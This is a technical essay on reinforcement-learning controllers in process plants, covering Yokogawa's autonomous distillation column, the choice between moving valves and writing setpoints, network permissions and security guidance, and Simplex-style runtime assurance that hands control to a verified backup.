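Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly estimate how good each action is in each state of the plant. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, give the standard relation for the best possible policy:

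$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value $Q^*$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected immediate reward $R$ plus the value of the best action in the next state $s'$, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. In the column, closing a steam valve might earn a high reward now because it saves energy, but have a low value because the level drifts out of its band ten minutes later.

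Estimating these values can take an impractical number of trials when a plant has many sensors and valves. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) explains how a closely related algorithm reduces that number, and the parts of FKDPP's name correspond to similar steps. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the combined action into parts. Ten valves with five possible moves each have nearly 10 million combinations, but only 50 moves if the algorithm can consider each valve separately. A "kernel" measures how similar two plant states are, which lets the algorithm estimate the value of a new state from similar ones it has already encountered. "Dynamic policy programming" changes the policy gradually with each update, so that learning stays stable even with few samples. In simulation, the related algorithm increased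 a vinyl acetate plant's output and performed comparably to a leading model-based controller.

For the butadiene column, the engineers first built a simulator of the plant. In each trial, the algorithm received simulated measurements, chose valve moves and used the resulting rewards or penalties to update its estimates. The penalty grew as the process moved away from the desired outcome. About 30 trials were enough, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president.

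That number excludes most of the work. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, attributes the fast learning partly to Yokogawa's knowledge of plant control (*AI's use in chemical plant operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2022). Someone has to build that knowledge into the simulator and the reward. The algorithm's settings also need tuning. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attempt to reduce that work. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months from its start in August 2020 to the end of the first autonomous run, and Yokogawa's consultant expects a typical installation to take one to two years.

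### From the simulator to the valves

Before the AI system controlled the plant, the engineers checked its proposed actions against past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They then tested it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training it.

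For the next six months, the AI system proposed values for the two valves, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the DCS. Sakura says this long period reduced the risk and helped the operators understand the model. The period also tested the AI system on the real column, under weather and feed conditions that no simulator reproduces exactly. But because operators could reject a bad value before it reached a valve, these months could not fully show how the column would behave without their checks.

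In the autonomous phase, the AI system sent commands through a standard software interface to the DCS, which passed them to the valves. Control was "direct" in the sense that no regulatory loop came between the AI system and the valves. Rule-based limits constrained the AI system's actions, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the AI system and return to normal DCS operation, in which they had set these two valves by hand.

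The first autonomous run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, exceeding its target of at least 30 days. It ended with a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The column made no off-specification product and nobody had to take over, though operators called their managers several times to ask whether they could stop the AI system. Staff told Yokogawa that the system was moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

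A revised model went into service in April 2022. Over the following year, it kept the level within about 5% of its target through a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C. The staff hoped to reduce that deviation to 2%. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and listed this as a sign of robustness. That claim is hard to reconcile with the introduction of a revised model after the 2022 shutdown.

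By 2026 the AI system had been in use for more than four years without problems attributable to the model, according to Sakura. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article that reports this, and the other accounts come from the two companies or from interviews with Yokogawa's staff. The length of service is still persuasive, because a plant that sells its product has little reason to keep an unreliable controller on a column for four years when the operators can switch it off.

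### What the 40% saving measures

Yokogawa reports that the AI system cut steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with the earlier manual control. This figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in one column.

Manual control is also a much easier baseline to beat than a good automatic controller. Operators who adjust two valves every 15 minutes may well keep extra steam flowing in case it rains, and any controller that acted more often could have reduced that excess. The accounts of the project do not state how often the AI system acts, so we cannot tell how much of the saving came from better decisions and how much from more frequent ones. Like Google's 30%, the Yokkaichi figure is a comparison with earlier operation, so changes in weather, feed or the supply of waste heat could account for part of it.

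The 40% saving is still real, but for these reasons it should not be compared with the 9% and 13% that Luo and colleagues measured in cooling plants as evidence that direct actuation saves more energy than setpoint changes.

### Valve openings or flow setpoints

Yokogawa's technical material is further evidence that the AI system sets valve openings and not the setpoints of flow loops. In its 2022 announcement, the company puts FKDPP in a different category from AI that enters target values for existing PID or APC loops. It also says FKDPP replaced manual work in which operators judged how far to open the valves and entered that value themselves.

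Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa said in a *Hydrocarbon Processing* interview, *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), that the AI algorithm "operated multiple valves". Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* offers "Direct Control" and "PID Setpoint Control" as separate modes.

The consultant interviewed by Chemical Processing, however, recalled that operators had changed both the control valves and a controller's setpoints, adjusting the setpoint every 10 to 15 minutes. He may have been using "set point" loosely for any value an operator enters, and the customer's name is wrong in the transcript. The earlier, more detailed material deserves more weight, and it makes valve openings much more likely than setpoints. A control diagram showing what sits between the DCS entry and each valve would settle the question.

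### Other uses of direct control

Tanoguchi estimated that plants can run around 50 to 70% of their control points without manual intervention, though he acknowledged that there are no accurate figures. If he is roughly right, many valves still depend on operators. These valves are the natural candidates for direct actuation, where a learned controller does not have to outperform a PID loop.

Yokogawa also sells FKDPP for equipment where PID control does work. On an experimental furnace, an automatically tuned PID controller took about 30 minutes to settle and the AI controller about 10, with less overshoot. Automatic tuning gives adequate settings that an engineer can often improve, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. The consultant reports that the AI system shortened fermentation from 336 to 240 hours in a trial with a Japanese craft brewer. He describes the task as managing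 temperature and time but does not say which commands the system sent.

It is also unclear whether the AI controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant write setpoints or move valves. The consultant calls the work a proof of concept in which several reinforcement-learning agents operated independently and complemented one another. The regulatory loops absorb part of the agents' effect on each other if they write setpoints. If they move valves, every movement by one agent disturbs the process for the others, so the agents have to be trained or tested together to show that they do not counteract one another.

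### Direct and PID-based policies in simulation

The Yokkaichi project compared an AI system with manual operation, so it cannot show whether the AI would have done better or worse through PID loops. Bloor and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, where substance A turns into the product B, which then turns into an unwanted substance C. The controllers had to hold the concentration of B and the liquid volume by changing the cooling jacket temperature and the inlet flow. Each run covered 25 minutes, with 120 decisions 12.5 seconds apart.

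The first controller was a neural network that set the two inputs directly. In the second, which Bloor and colleagues call control-informed reinforcement learning, a network chose the gains of two PID controllers at every step, and the PID controllers set the inputs. The benchmark was a PID controller with fixed gains, tuned on the setpoints used to train the networks.

In the PID-based design, each controller computes the change in its input:

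$$\Delta u_t = K_p\, \Delta e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\, e_t\, \Delta t + K_p\, \tau_d\, \frac{\Delta^2 e_t}{\Delta t}$$

The network supplies the gain $K_p$, the integral time $\tau_i$ and the derivative time $\tau_d$. $\Delta e$ is the change in the error, and $\Delta^2 e$ is the change in that change. Because the formula gives an increment, a sudden change of gains does not make the input jump. The middle term is the integral action, which the direct network lacks, so that network must learn from examples how to correct errors.

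The scores below are total rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

| Test | Network sets inputs directly | Network sets PID gains | Fixed PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setpoints, one outside the training range | −2.08 | −1.33 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured change in feed concentration | −1.76 | −1.38 | not reported |
| Setpoint near the maximum concentration of B | not reported | −4.04; −2.07 after extra training | −6.81 |

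The direct network did worse than a fixed PID controller on new setpoints. It tracked poorly at the setpoint outside its training range. It also needed layers of 128 neurons to match the training performance that the PID-based design reached with 16.

The direct network was off target both before and after the unmeasured change in feed concentration. It had learned a compromise between the feed conditions in its training data. The test was fairly mild, since the concentration of 1.75 mol/m³ lay between the training values of 1.6 and 1.9. This weakness is expected in a policy without integral action, and a direct network that also received the accumulated error as an input might have done considerably better.

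The PID layer did not make the controller safe under all conditions. When the jacket is hotter than about 390 K, further heating destroys more B than it creates, so a controller that responds to a shortage of B by adding heat lowers the concentration further. Both the fixed PID controller and the PID-based network became unstable in this region. The network learned to reduce its gain and hold the reactor steady only after its training included these temperatures. Keeping PID loops under an AI system for their stability works only near the conditions for which their gains were chosen.

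Bloor and colleagues call the advantage over fixed PID in normal operation marginal, and suspect that it may come partly from over-tuning the benchmark to the training setpoints. The study also does not model the valve. Its "direct" network sets a jacket temperature and a flow, which inner loops would usually deliver in a real plant. The comparison is therefore informative about integral action and extrapolation, but a network that moved a valve would also have to handle the valve's nonlinearity and a varying supply pressure.

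Based on the published settings, training the PID-based network used up to 6,840 simulated runs, compared with about 30 trials for FKDPP, but took only about ten minutes on a laptop. The number of trials hardly matters with a simulator this fast, but becomes very important when each trial has to run on a detailed model of a whole plant or on the plant itself.

### What a policy gives up by working through PID

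A drawback of keeping the PID controllers is that each one still pairs one measurement with one valve. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Plantwide Control*, simulated a reactor and a distillation column with a recycle stream between them. A network again chose the gains, for three PID controllers. They measured performance by the integral square error, which adds up the squared deviation of the column's product composition from its target.

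PID controllers tuned by the network had an error of 0.033, barely lower than the 0.035 of those tuned by a standard relay test, in which an engineer makes the loop oscillate and derives the gains from its response. Fixed gains from a numerical optimiser gave an error of 0.044. A nonlinear predictive controller reached 0.017, about half the network's error, because it also changed the reactor's jacket temperature to help the column reach its target, which the PID controllers could not do with any tuning.

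The predictive controller had an advantage, but its error grew when the simulated catalyst lost activity because its model no longer matched the plant. The PID-based controllers stayed steady until the catalyst had degraded badly. This study did not include a network that set the inputs directly, so it does not show whether such a network would have coordinated the two units as well as the predictive controller did.

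The Yokkaichi case suggests that direct actuation is most likely to be worth its risks when several valves affect the same variables and have to move together. Staff there remarked that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time, whereas FKDPP can. Separate PID loops cannot plan a joint movement either, so a policy that commands all the valves could improve on them. When each valve mainly affects one measurement, there is much less room for improvement, and the policy must still do all the work of the PID loop.

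### Blending learned and conventional outputs

A plant can also combine the two sets of commands. *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes running a learned controller beside an existing PID or predictive controller and sending the plant a weighted sum of their outputs. If the weights add up to 1, the command is

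$$u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{PID}} + w\,u_{\text{RL}}.$$

At first the learned controller only learns from the conventional controller's inputs, and its weight $w$ is small. As its expected reward approaches the best achievable value, $w$ rises and the conventional controller fades out. The proposal's test case is a simulated stirred-tank reactor with random starting states, disturbances and setpoint changes. The proposal also allows for retraining when the plant slowly changes. According to the conference abstract, the learned controller eventually outperforms the PID controller it learned from, but the abstract gives no figures.

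While the PID controller still has a substantial share of the command, its integral action can compensate for errors in the learned output. Suppose the acetone reactor needs a heating command of 0.61 but the learned controller outputs 0.80. If the learned controller's weight $w$ is 0.3, the PID output falls to about 0.53, which brings the combined command to 0.61 and returns the reactor to its target. If $w$ is 0.8, the PID output would have to fall to −0.15. It stops at its lower limit of zero, so the command stays at 0.64 and the reactor remains too hot. In this example, the PID controller can no longer fully compensate once $w$ exceeds about 0.76. It corrects disturbances more slowly well before that point, because it acts on the valve with only a fraction $1-w$ of its normal gain.

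The weight $w$ also depends on the learned controller's estimate of its own future reward. In conditions unlike those it trained on, that estimate may be too high while its output is wrong, so $w$ would be large when the plant most needs the PID controller. A fixed ceiling on $w$ would keep part of the PID controller's correction but lose some of the improvement the learned controller could otherwise deliver.

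## Network levels and permission to write to the control system

An AI system's command, whether a setpoint or a valve opening, travels from the computer running the model to the controller that carries it out. A model running on an edge controller beside the equipment can send the command almost directly. A command from the cloud crosses several networks, and the company has to decide who may write to its control system from outside.

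### The route from a cloud to a controller

To raise the acetone reactor's setpoint from 336 to 338 K, an AI system in a cloud sends a message that typically enters the company's business network, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model. The message then enters a demilitarised zone, a buffer network whose servers pass messages on so that no outside computer connects directly to the plant. From there it goes to a site-wide server at level 3 and then to the supervisory system at level 2, which writes the new value into the loop's controller at level 1. A message from an AI system at level 4 doesn't have to cross the internet, and one from level 3 starts inside the plant network.

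Each server on the way can check the command against different information. A server in the demilitarised zone can verify the sender, while the supervisory system can also check whether the loop is in automatic. The level 1 controller applies its range and rate limits last. These limits still apply if an intruder has broken into the levels above, unless the intruder can change them too.

A ten-second delay hardly matters for a system that decides every five minutes, but it would take up most of the 12.5 seconds between decisions in the reactor that Bloor and colleagues simulated. An AI system that directly actuates a fast loop therefore has to run close to the equipment, whereas one that writes setpoints can run further away.

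The effect of a lost message depends on how the command is worded. If the setpoint is 336 K and the command "set the temperature to 338 K" is lost, the setpoint doesn't change and the AI system can safely send the command again. If the command is "raise the temperature by 2 K" and only the acknowledgement is lost, the setpoint is already at 338 K, and sending the command again raises it to 340 K.

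An intruder may also forge a command. OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, has security mechanisms against this. But Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) caution in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that OPC UA is not secure by default and needs thorough configuration.

### What the security agencies advise

Nine security agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. This voluntary guidance sorts AI uses by Purdue level. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

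In its examples for each level, the models closest to control are at level 1. None of the examples is an AI system that writes setpoints from level 3 or above, although Google's cloud software was already controlling data-centre cooling in 2018.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The advice does not distinguish between setpoints and valve commands.

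Approving every action is a lot of work. A system that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and each may change several variables. Operators at Yokkaichi entered the AI system's values themselves for six months, but for only two valves. Google's operators found the equivalent work too laborious. The guidance also describes a lighter form of supervision for AI that updates control logic, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state can determine when a person has to intervene. The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and logs that record the AI system under its own identity.

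The agencies warn more strongly about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because a model can invent a plausible but false answer. They add that the same inputs can produce different responses, because developers usually build in some randomness, and that the reasons for a decision are hard to audit.

It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. Deciding whether to start emergency cooling counts, but choosing a reactor temperature to cut costs slightly during normal operation probably does not. The language models that Vyas and Mercangöz tested in simulation could make both kinds of decision, so a plant that followed the guidance would have to set permissions for each kind separately.

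### Data that flows out and commands that must come in

The agencies prefer designs where the plant pushes data out to the AI system, or passes it through an intermediary, without giving the AI system persistent access to the plant network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no standing connection into the plant. The agencies also recommend one-way transfer for data that goes to business networks.

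But closed-loop control needs traffic in both directions. If data can only leave the plant, an AI system outside it can predict and recommend but cannot change a setpoint. One solution is to run the trained model inside the plant network, for example on an edge controller, and send out only the data needed for monitoring and retraining. Another is to have an operator enter each recommendation, which requires the labour just described.

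A company can also build a separate inward path that accepts only checked requests. This seems compatible with the guidance, because the agencies object to persistent inbound access and such a path does not let the AI system connect to the controllers. The path is still an entry point to the control network, and its security depends on the checks.

### NAMUR's verification of request

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a design for such a path, called the NAMUR Open Architecture. It leaves the existing control system in place and adds a separate domain for monitoring and optimisation. Data leaves the control system through a data diode, which allows traffic in one direction only. Anything that comes back must pass through a "verification of request", which NAMUR recommendation NE 178 specifies.

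Zhao and colleagues built a version of this on one industrial computer and tested it on a laboratory plant. They sent one valid request, to run a stirrer at 700 revolutions per minute, and tested seven situations in which the system should change nothing.

| Step | What the system checks or does | What the tests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and may they make this change? | An unknown user; an operator without permission to change the motor speed |
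| 2. Request verification | Is the request complete and valid? | A request with no description |
| 3. Mapping | Which control parameters would change? | A type of change with no mapping rule |
| 4. Propagation | Stores the request in a priority queue | Nothing to refuse; the test used an empty queue |
| 5. Acceptance | Is the equipment ready for the change? | A request made while a required person was absent |
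| 6. Mapping verification | Are the resulting values within their limits? | A value outside the permitted range |

In the third step, the system translates a general request into the plant's own parameters, so the sender does not need to know how the control system is built. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* adds that the feedback also conceals internal details. Ginter, in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, reports that newer guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly recommends abstracting the instructions a plant receives from outside. (Ginter writes for a supplier of one-way network hardware.)

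A request must succeed completely or not at all. If a recipe requires feeds in fixed proportions, raising one without the others would spoil the mixture.

The last two steps use live data from the plant, so they can reject a command that would be harmless at another time. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) demonstrates this with a water tank. An outside application asks to close the inlet valve, and the system rejects the request if the water level is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum thresholds. This request is for a valve position, so the same path can carry actuator commands as well as setpoints. But the process has six steps, including a queue, so it suits occasional changes much better than a stream of valve movements.

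All eight tests by Zhao and colleagues gave the expected result. However, nobody tried to break in, and operators triggered the requests by hand because the cloud connection was not finished. The tests therefore show that the rules work as written, but not how the system would handle a determined intruder or an AI system that sends many requests.

Two design choices would also need attention before an AI system used it. The queue keeps requests through a power cut, so they are not lost, but an old request may take effect later. The rules for the second step do not check a request's age, and the valid sample request had a creation time more than 13 minutes before the system received it. Someone may have typed that time by hand, but a plant would still need an expiry rule. The system also trusts an optimiser installed on the same computer and exempts it from the first step, so a compromised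 AI system there would not have to prove its identity.

Zhao and colleagues mention commercial versions from ABB and Emerson but think industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178. Work on the wider architecture also continues. According to ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim*, a joint working group first met in December 2025 to plan specifications and tests for 2026.

### Oldsmar: a dangerous setpoint

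An event at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, shows how much harm a setpoint change could do without access to a valve or pump. The plant supplies 15,000 customers and adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to control the water's acidity. On 5 February 2021, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), an operator watched the cursor move across the screen and raise the lye setpoint from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back at once, and the water was unaffected. Officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the water supply, and that other alarms and safeguards were in place.

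MITRE's *Oldsmar Treatment Plant Intrusion*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber attacks that MITRE has since deprecated, classes this as a change of setpoints. The dosing equipment could have caused harm while working correctly, because it would have been following a dangerous target. A range check could have rejected the value, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, the plant allowed a wide range because its brackish groundwater needs different doses at different times. Limits that suit normal operation may therefore be too wide to prevent harm.

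Early accounts, which blamed an outside attacker using the plant's remote-access software, are now in doubt. CISA's amended advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, acknowledges that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. In 2023, CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported a former city manager's claim that the employee who caught the change had probably caused it at the keyboard. An information-sharing centre for water utilities had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros. The sheriff's office said the case was still open.

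Oldsmar is therefore weak evidence about hackers, but the doubts matter less for the design of setpoint limits, because a typing error or an attack would have sent the same value to the same setpoint, and a faulty AI system could do the same.

CISA recommends physical limits that prevent harm whatever its cause, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Such a pump protects against both bad setpoints and bad pump commands. At Oldsmar, the pump would still have to be large enough to deliver the highest dose the groundwater requires.

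### Authority and slow changes

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that the risk comes from an AI system's authority (what it may change), not its capability (what it can work out). A model that understands a reactor perfectly but can only give advice may mislead an operator, but it cannot directly heat the reactor. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, adds that the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence shortens as the AI system moves closer to direct control.

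The slogan is slightly overstated, and Koelemij also writes that risk emerges when capability and authority combine. A weak model will probably make more mistakes than a strong one with the same permissions, but an intruder who controls the strong model could use it to find harmful combinations of permitted changes that the weak one would miss. Authority is still the better starting point for a plant's engineers because they can set it precisely and enforce it outside the model.

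Koelemij's most useful warning is that a compromised AI system can make small adjustments that each look reasonable but together reduce the plant's margin of safety, without causing a sudden trip. He cites no industrial case, but arithmetic supports his argument. If the Oldsmar system had limited each change to 10%, the jump to 11,100 parts per million would have been impossible in one step. Fifty permitted increases, one every five minutes, would still have reached that level in just over four hours.

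A fixed upper limit stops such a climb, but the reactor can still lose part of its margin to the trip before reaching that limit. In the acetone plant, nine steps of at most 0.5 K take the reactor from its normal 335.74 K to the permitted maximum of 340 K. This reduces the distance to the trip at 348 K by about a third, from 12.3 to 8 K, although every request is within the range and rate limits. Detecting this requires a check on the total change or on the remaining margin.

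Stale or false data can have a similar effect even when the AI system itself has not been compromised. Koelemij points out that an AI system acts on a digital picture of the plant, so it can make a logical decision that is wrong for the real process. Authentication does not stop the resulting command, because it comes from the authorised system.

### What an intruder gains

The consequences of a break-in depend on which part of the chain the intruder controls.

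| What the intruder controls | If the AI system writes setpoints | If the AI system moves valves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's output | Can choose any permitted setpoints, which the loops then pursue | Can choose any permitted valve openings, in any combination |
| The measurements sent to the AI system | Can cause bad setpoints, but the loops still use their own measurements | Can cause wrong valve movements, with no loop to correct them |
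| The connection to the plant | Can block new setpoints; the loops hold the last ones | Can stop all correction by the AI system until a backup takes over |
| The supervisory system at level 2 | Can often change setpoints or switch loops to manual and set the valves | Can often override the AI system and set the valves |

An intruder who takes over the AI system usually gains more control over the same equipment if the AI actuates it directly than if it only changes setpoints. They could fully open a heating valve while closing the cooling, but an intruder with access only to setpoints has to work through control loops that move the valves according to their own tuning. Restricting the AI to setpoints loses this advantage if the intruder reaches the supervisory system or falsifies a reading at the sensor, because the loop uses that reading too.

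How much an intruder could do also depends on how many variables the AI system can change. The AI system at Yokkaichi commands two valves on one column. One that writes setpoints across a whole site could give an intruder far more influence, especially if it can also start and stop machines, as the one tested by Luo and colleagues can. A cloud service that writes setpoints may also be easier to reach than a controller on the plant floor, because its commands cross more networks.

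Under either arrangement, the intruder gains most if the AI system's account can also change the limits placed on that system. Koelemij therefore argues that AI systems should have no permission to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or to bypass safeguards. The same reasoning applies to the range and rate limits in the level 1 controller and to the rules that verify outside requests.

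## Switching from an AI controller to a trusted backup

A series of commands can be harmful even if each one stays within range and rate limits. Runtime assurance addresses this by monitoring an unverified controller and overriding it before it can violate a safety property. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, hands control to a simple backup controller while the backup can still keep the plant safe.

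### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed Simplex so that a running plant could try new control software and fall back on trusted software if the new version misbehaved. The idea grew out of a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) describes a plant where researchers had found better setpoints and a better processing sequence, but the line manager did not want to install them. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped the process.

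The architecture has three parts. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is simpler and may perform worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the plant within its limits. The decision module monitors the plant and chooses which controller runs it. An AI system serves as the advanced controller, and the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works internally.

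Lui Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 article. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about that article, gives its model of software reliability, which for a fixed period of operation comes down to

$$R = e^{-C/E},$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the software and $E$ the effort spent on developing it. With $C = 1$ and $E = 10$, the reliability is 0.90. If the same team splits up to write three versions that vote, each version gets a third of the effort and has a reliability of 0.74. The majority is then right only 83% of the time, even if the versions fail independently. The model is an assumption and not a measurement, but it explains why Sha preferred one small, dependable component to several complex ones. Voting among AI controllers has a further weakness, since models trained on the same simulator are likely to share its errors.

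Sha illustrates the idea with the Boeing 777 in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The plane's normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

The decision module rejects any command that might take the plant to a state from which the backup could not recover it. It accepts all other commands and does not have to judge whether they are good ones. Engineers still have to verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the backup or the decision module, that both of these run on time, and that the backup works correctly under every fault the designers assumed.

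### When to switch

The decision module has to switch while the plant is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant within its safe operating limits. Switching at a safety limit would be too late. For a small ground robot whose backup is to brake, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this region by the braking distance, $v^2/(2a)$. At 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 m to stop, plus a safety margin.

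The decision module also looks at the plant only at intervals, and the advanced controller can do harm in between. The rule is therefore that one more interval of the worst possible command must leave the plant recoverable. If $x$ is the plant's present state, $f(x,u)$ its state after one interval of command $u$, and $\mathcal{R}$ the recoverable region, the advanced controller may continue only if

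$$f(x,u) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{for every command } u \text{ it could send.}$$

The plant must also stay within its safe limits throughout the interval.

Suppose a tank with an area of 4 m² overflows at a level of 3.0 m. An AI system controls the inlet valve. The worst inflow is 0.04 m³/s, and nothing flows out. The baseline controller closes the valve at a steady rate over 10 seconds.

With the valve fully open, the level rises by 0.04/4 = 0.01 m per second. While the valve closes, the average inflow is half the maximum, so 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 m³ enters and raises the level by 0.05 m. The baseline controller can therefore prevent an overflow only if it takes over when the level is at or below 2.95 m. If the decision module checks the level every 60 seconds, the level can rise 0.60 m before the next check, so the module must switch to the baseline controller at 2.35 m. With a check every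 second, the level can rise only 0.01 m between checks, and the AI system can stay in control until 2.94 m.

Frequent checks let the AI system use nearly 0.6 m more of the tank, without any change to the AI system or the backup. The AI system doesn't have to run as often as the checks. It can decide every five minutes while a decision module checks every second, provided the module can take over the valve at any time.

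Checking the actual command instead of the worst possible one also lets the AI system stay in control at higher levels. Suppose the valve is 25% open and the AI system proposes to keep it there for the next 60 seconds. The level would rise by only 0.15 m, and closing the valve afterwards would add about 0.003 m, so the decision module could accept the command at levels up to about 2.84 m. It must then prevent the AI system from opening the valve further before the next check.

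These thresholds are valid only if the numbers used to calculate them are accurate. If wear makes the valve take 30 seconds to close, it lets in enough water while closing to raise the level by 0.15 m, and both thresholds must be lowered by 0.10 m. If the valve sticks open, no level is recoverable and the tank needs protection that doesn't use this valve.

### Describing the region mathematically

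A real plant has many variables, and whether one value is safe depends on the others. A reactor at 342 K with a hot jacket may be closer to trouble than one at 345 K with a cool jacket. Engineers often describe the recoverable region with a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls as the baseline controller brings the plant back to its target. If $x$ holds the deviations from that target and the plant under baseline control follows $\dot{x} = Ax$, the function is

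$$V(x) = x^{\top} P x, \quad \text{with} \quad A^{\top} P + P A = -Q.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite matrices, so $V$ is positive everywhere except at the target and falls over time. The states with $V(x) \leq c$ form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid with more than two variables. A plant that starts inside the ellipse stays inside and moves towards the target. Designers use the largest such ellipse that fits within the safe operating limits as the recoverable region.

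The elliptical region is centred on the baseline controller's target, so it moves when the setpoint changes. An AI system with setpoint authority could weaken its backup if the backup loop kept using the AI system's last setpoint. To avoid this, designers can prove that the region holds for every permitted setpoint, or have the backup return to its own setpoint.

An ellipse may leave out many states that are in fact recoverable. A barrier certificate can have other shapes. It is a function $B(x)$ that is negative at every unsafe state and satisfies

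$$\dot{B}(x) + \sigma(B(x)) \geq 0$$

under baseline control, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. At the boundary, where $B = 0$, this means that $B$ cannot fall any further, so the plant cannot cross into the unsafe states. For the tank, with level $h$ and valve opening $v$ between 0 and 1, a suitable function is

$$B = 3.0 - h - 0.05\,v^2.$$

The last term is how much $h$ will still rise while the valve closes. As the baseline controller closes the valve, $h$ grows exactly as fast as this term shrinks, so $B$ stays constant and the tank does not overflow.

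Yang, Islam and colleagues brought these functions into Simplex in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) then derived the switching rule from the certificate automatically in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. Their decision module predicts $B$ one interval ahead with a Taylor series, subtracts the largest possible error of that prediction, and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if a variable might leave the range where the error bound holds. With the tank's valve fully open, $B$ falls by 0.6 in 60 seconds, so the module switches when $2.95 - h - 0.6 \leq 0$, which is again at 2.35 m.

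Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. A neural network controlled the voltage, with a conventional proportional controller as its backup. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and the switching rule was not overly conservative. However, the proof depends on the plant model. One of their two ways of finding a certificate works only for equations that are polynomial or can be rewritten as polynomials, which makes it awkward to use for reaction rates that grow exponentially with temperature. *A Barrier Certificate-based Neural Simplex Architecture* (Damare, 2023) extends the approach to approximate models with known error bounds. This suits process plants better, but someone still has to establish the bounds.

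### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays off after a switch until a person turns it back on. Neural Simplex, the version by Phan and colleagues, retrains the AI controller while the backup runs the plant, then returns control to it automatically. During retraining, the AI controller keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. A simulator predicts the effect of each command, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. Neural Simplex returns control when, for example, a simulation predicts that the AI controller would not trigger another switch within a set time.

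In 10,000 simulated runs of the ground robot, the backup had to take over in 456. Retraining the AI controller during those periods reduced its failures. Without a backup, the original controller made an unrecoverable move in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in 8. The retrained controller also reached its target in 970 runs, compared with 865 for the original.

Another of their experiments, on balancing a pendulum, shows that an AI controller may come to depend on the backup if its training ignores the commands the backup rejects. When the backup replaced each unrecoverable command and the training used only the replacement, the resulting policies made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 tests. When the training instead penalised the original command, the policies made no unrecoverable moves.

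Their artificial pancreas is closer to a chemical process. The controller can add insulin but cannot remove it, so the backup's strongest action is to stop the pump. Similarly, a controller that doses a reagent into a batch may be able to stop the feed but not remove what it has already added. The recoverable region must account for the future effect of material already in the vessel. Retraining also worked well for the pancreas, but Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the first controller, which left a lot of room for improvement.

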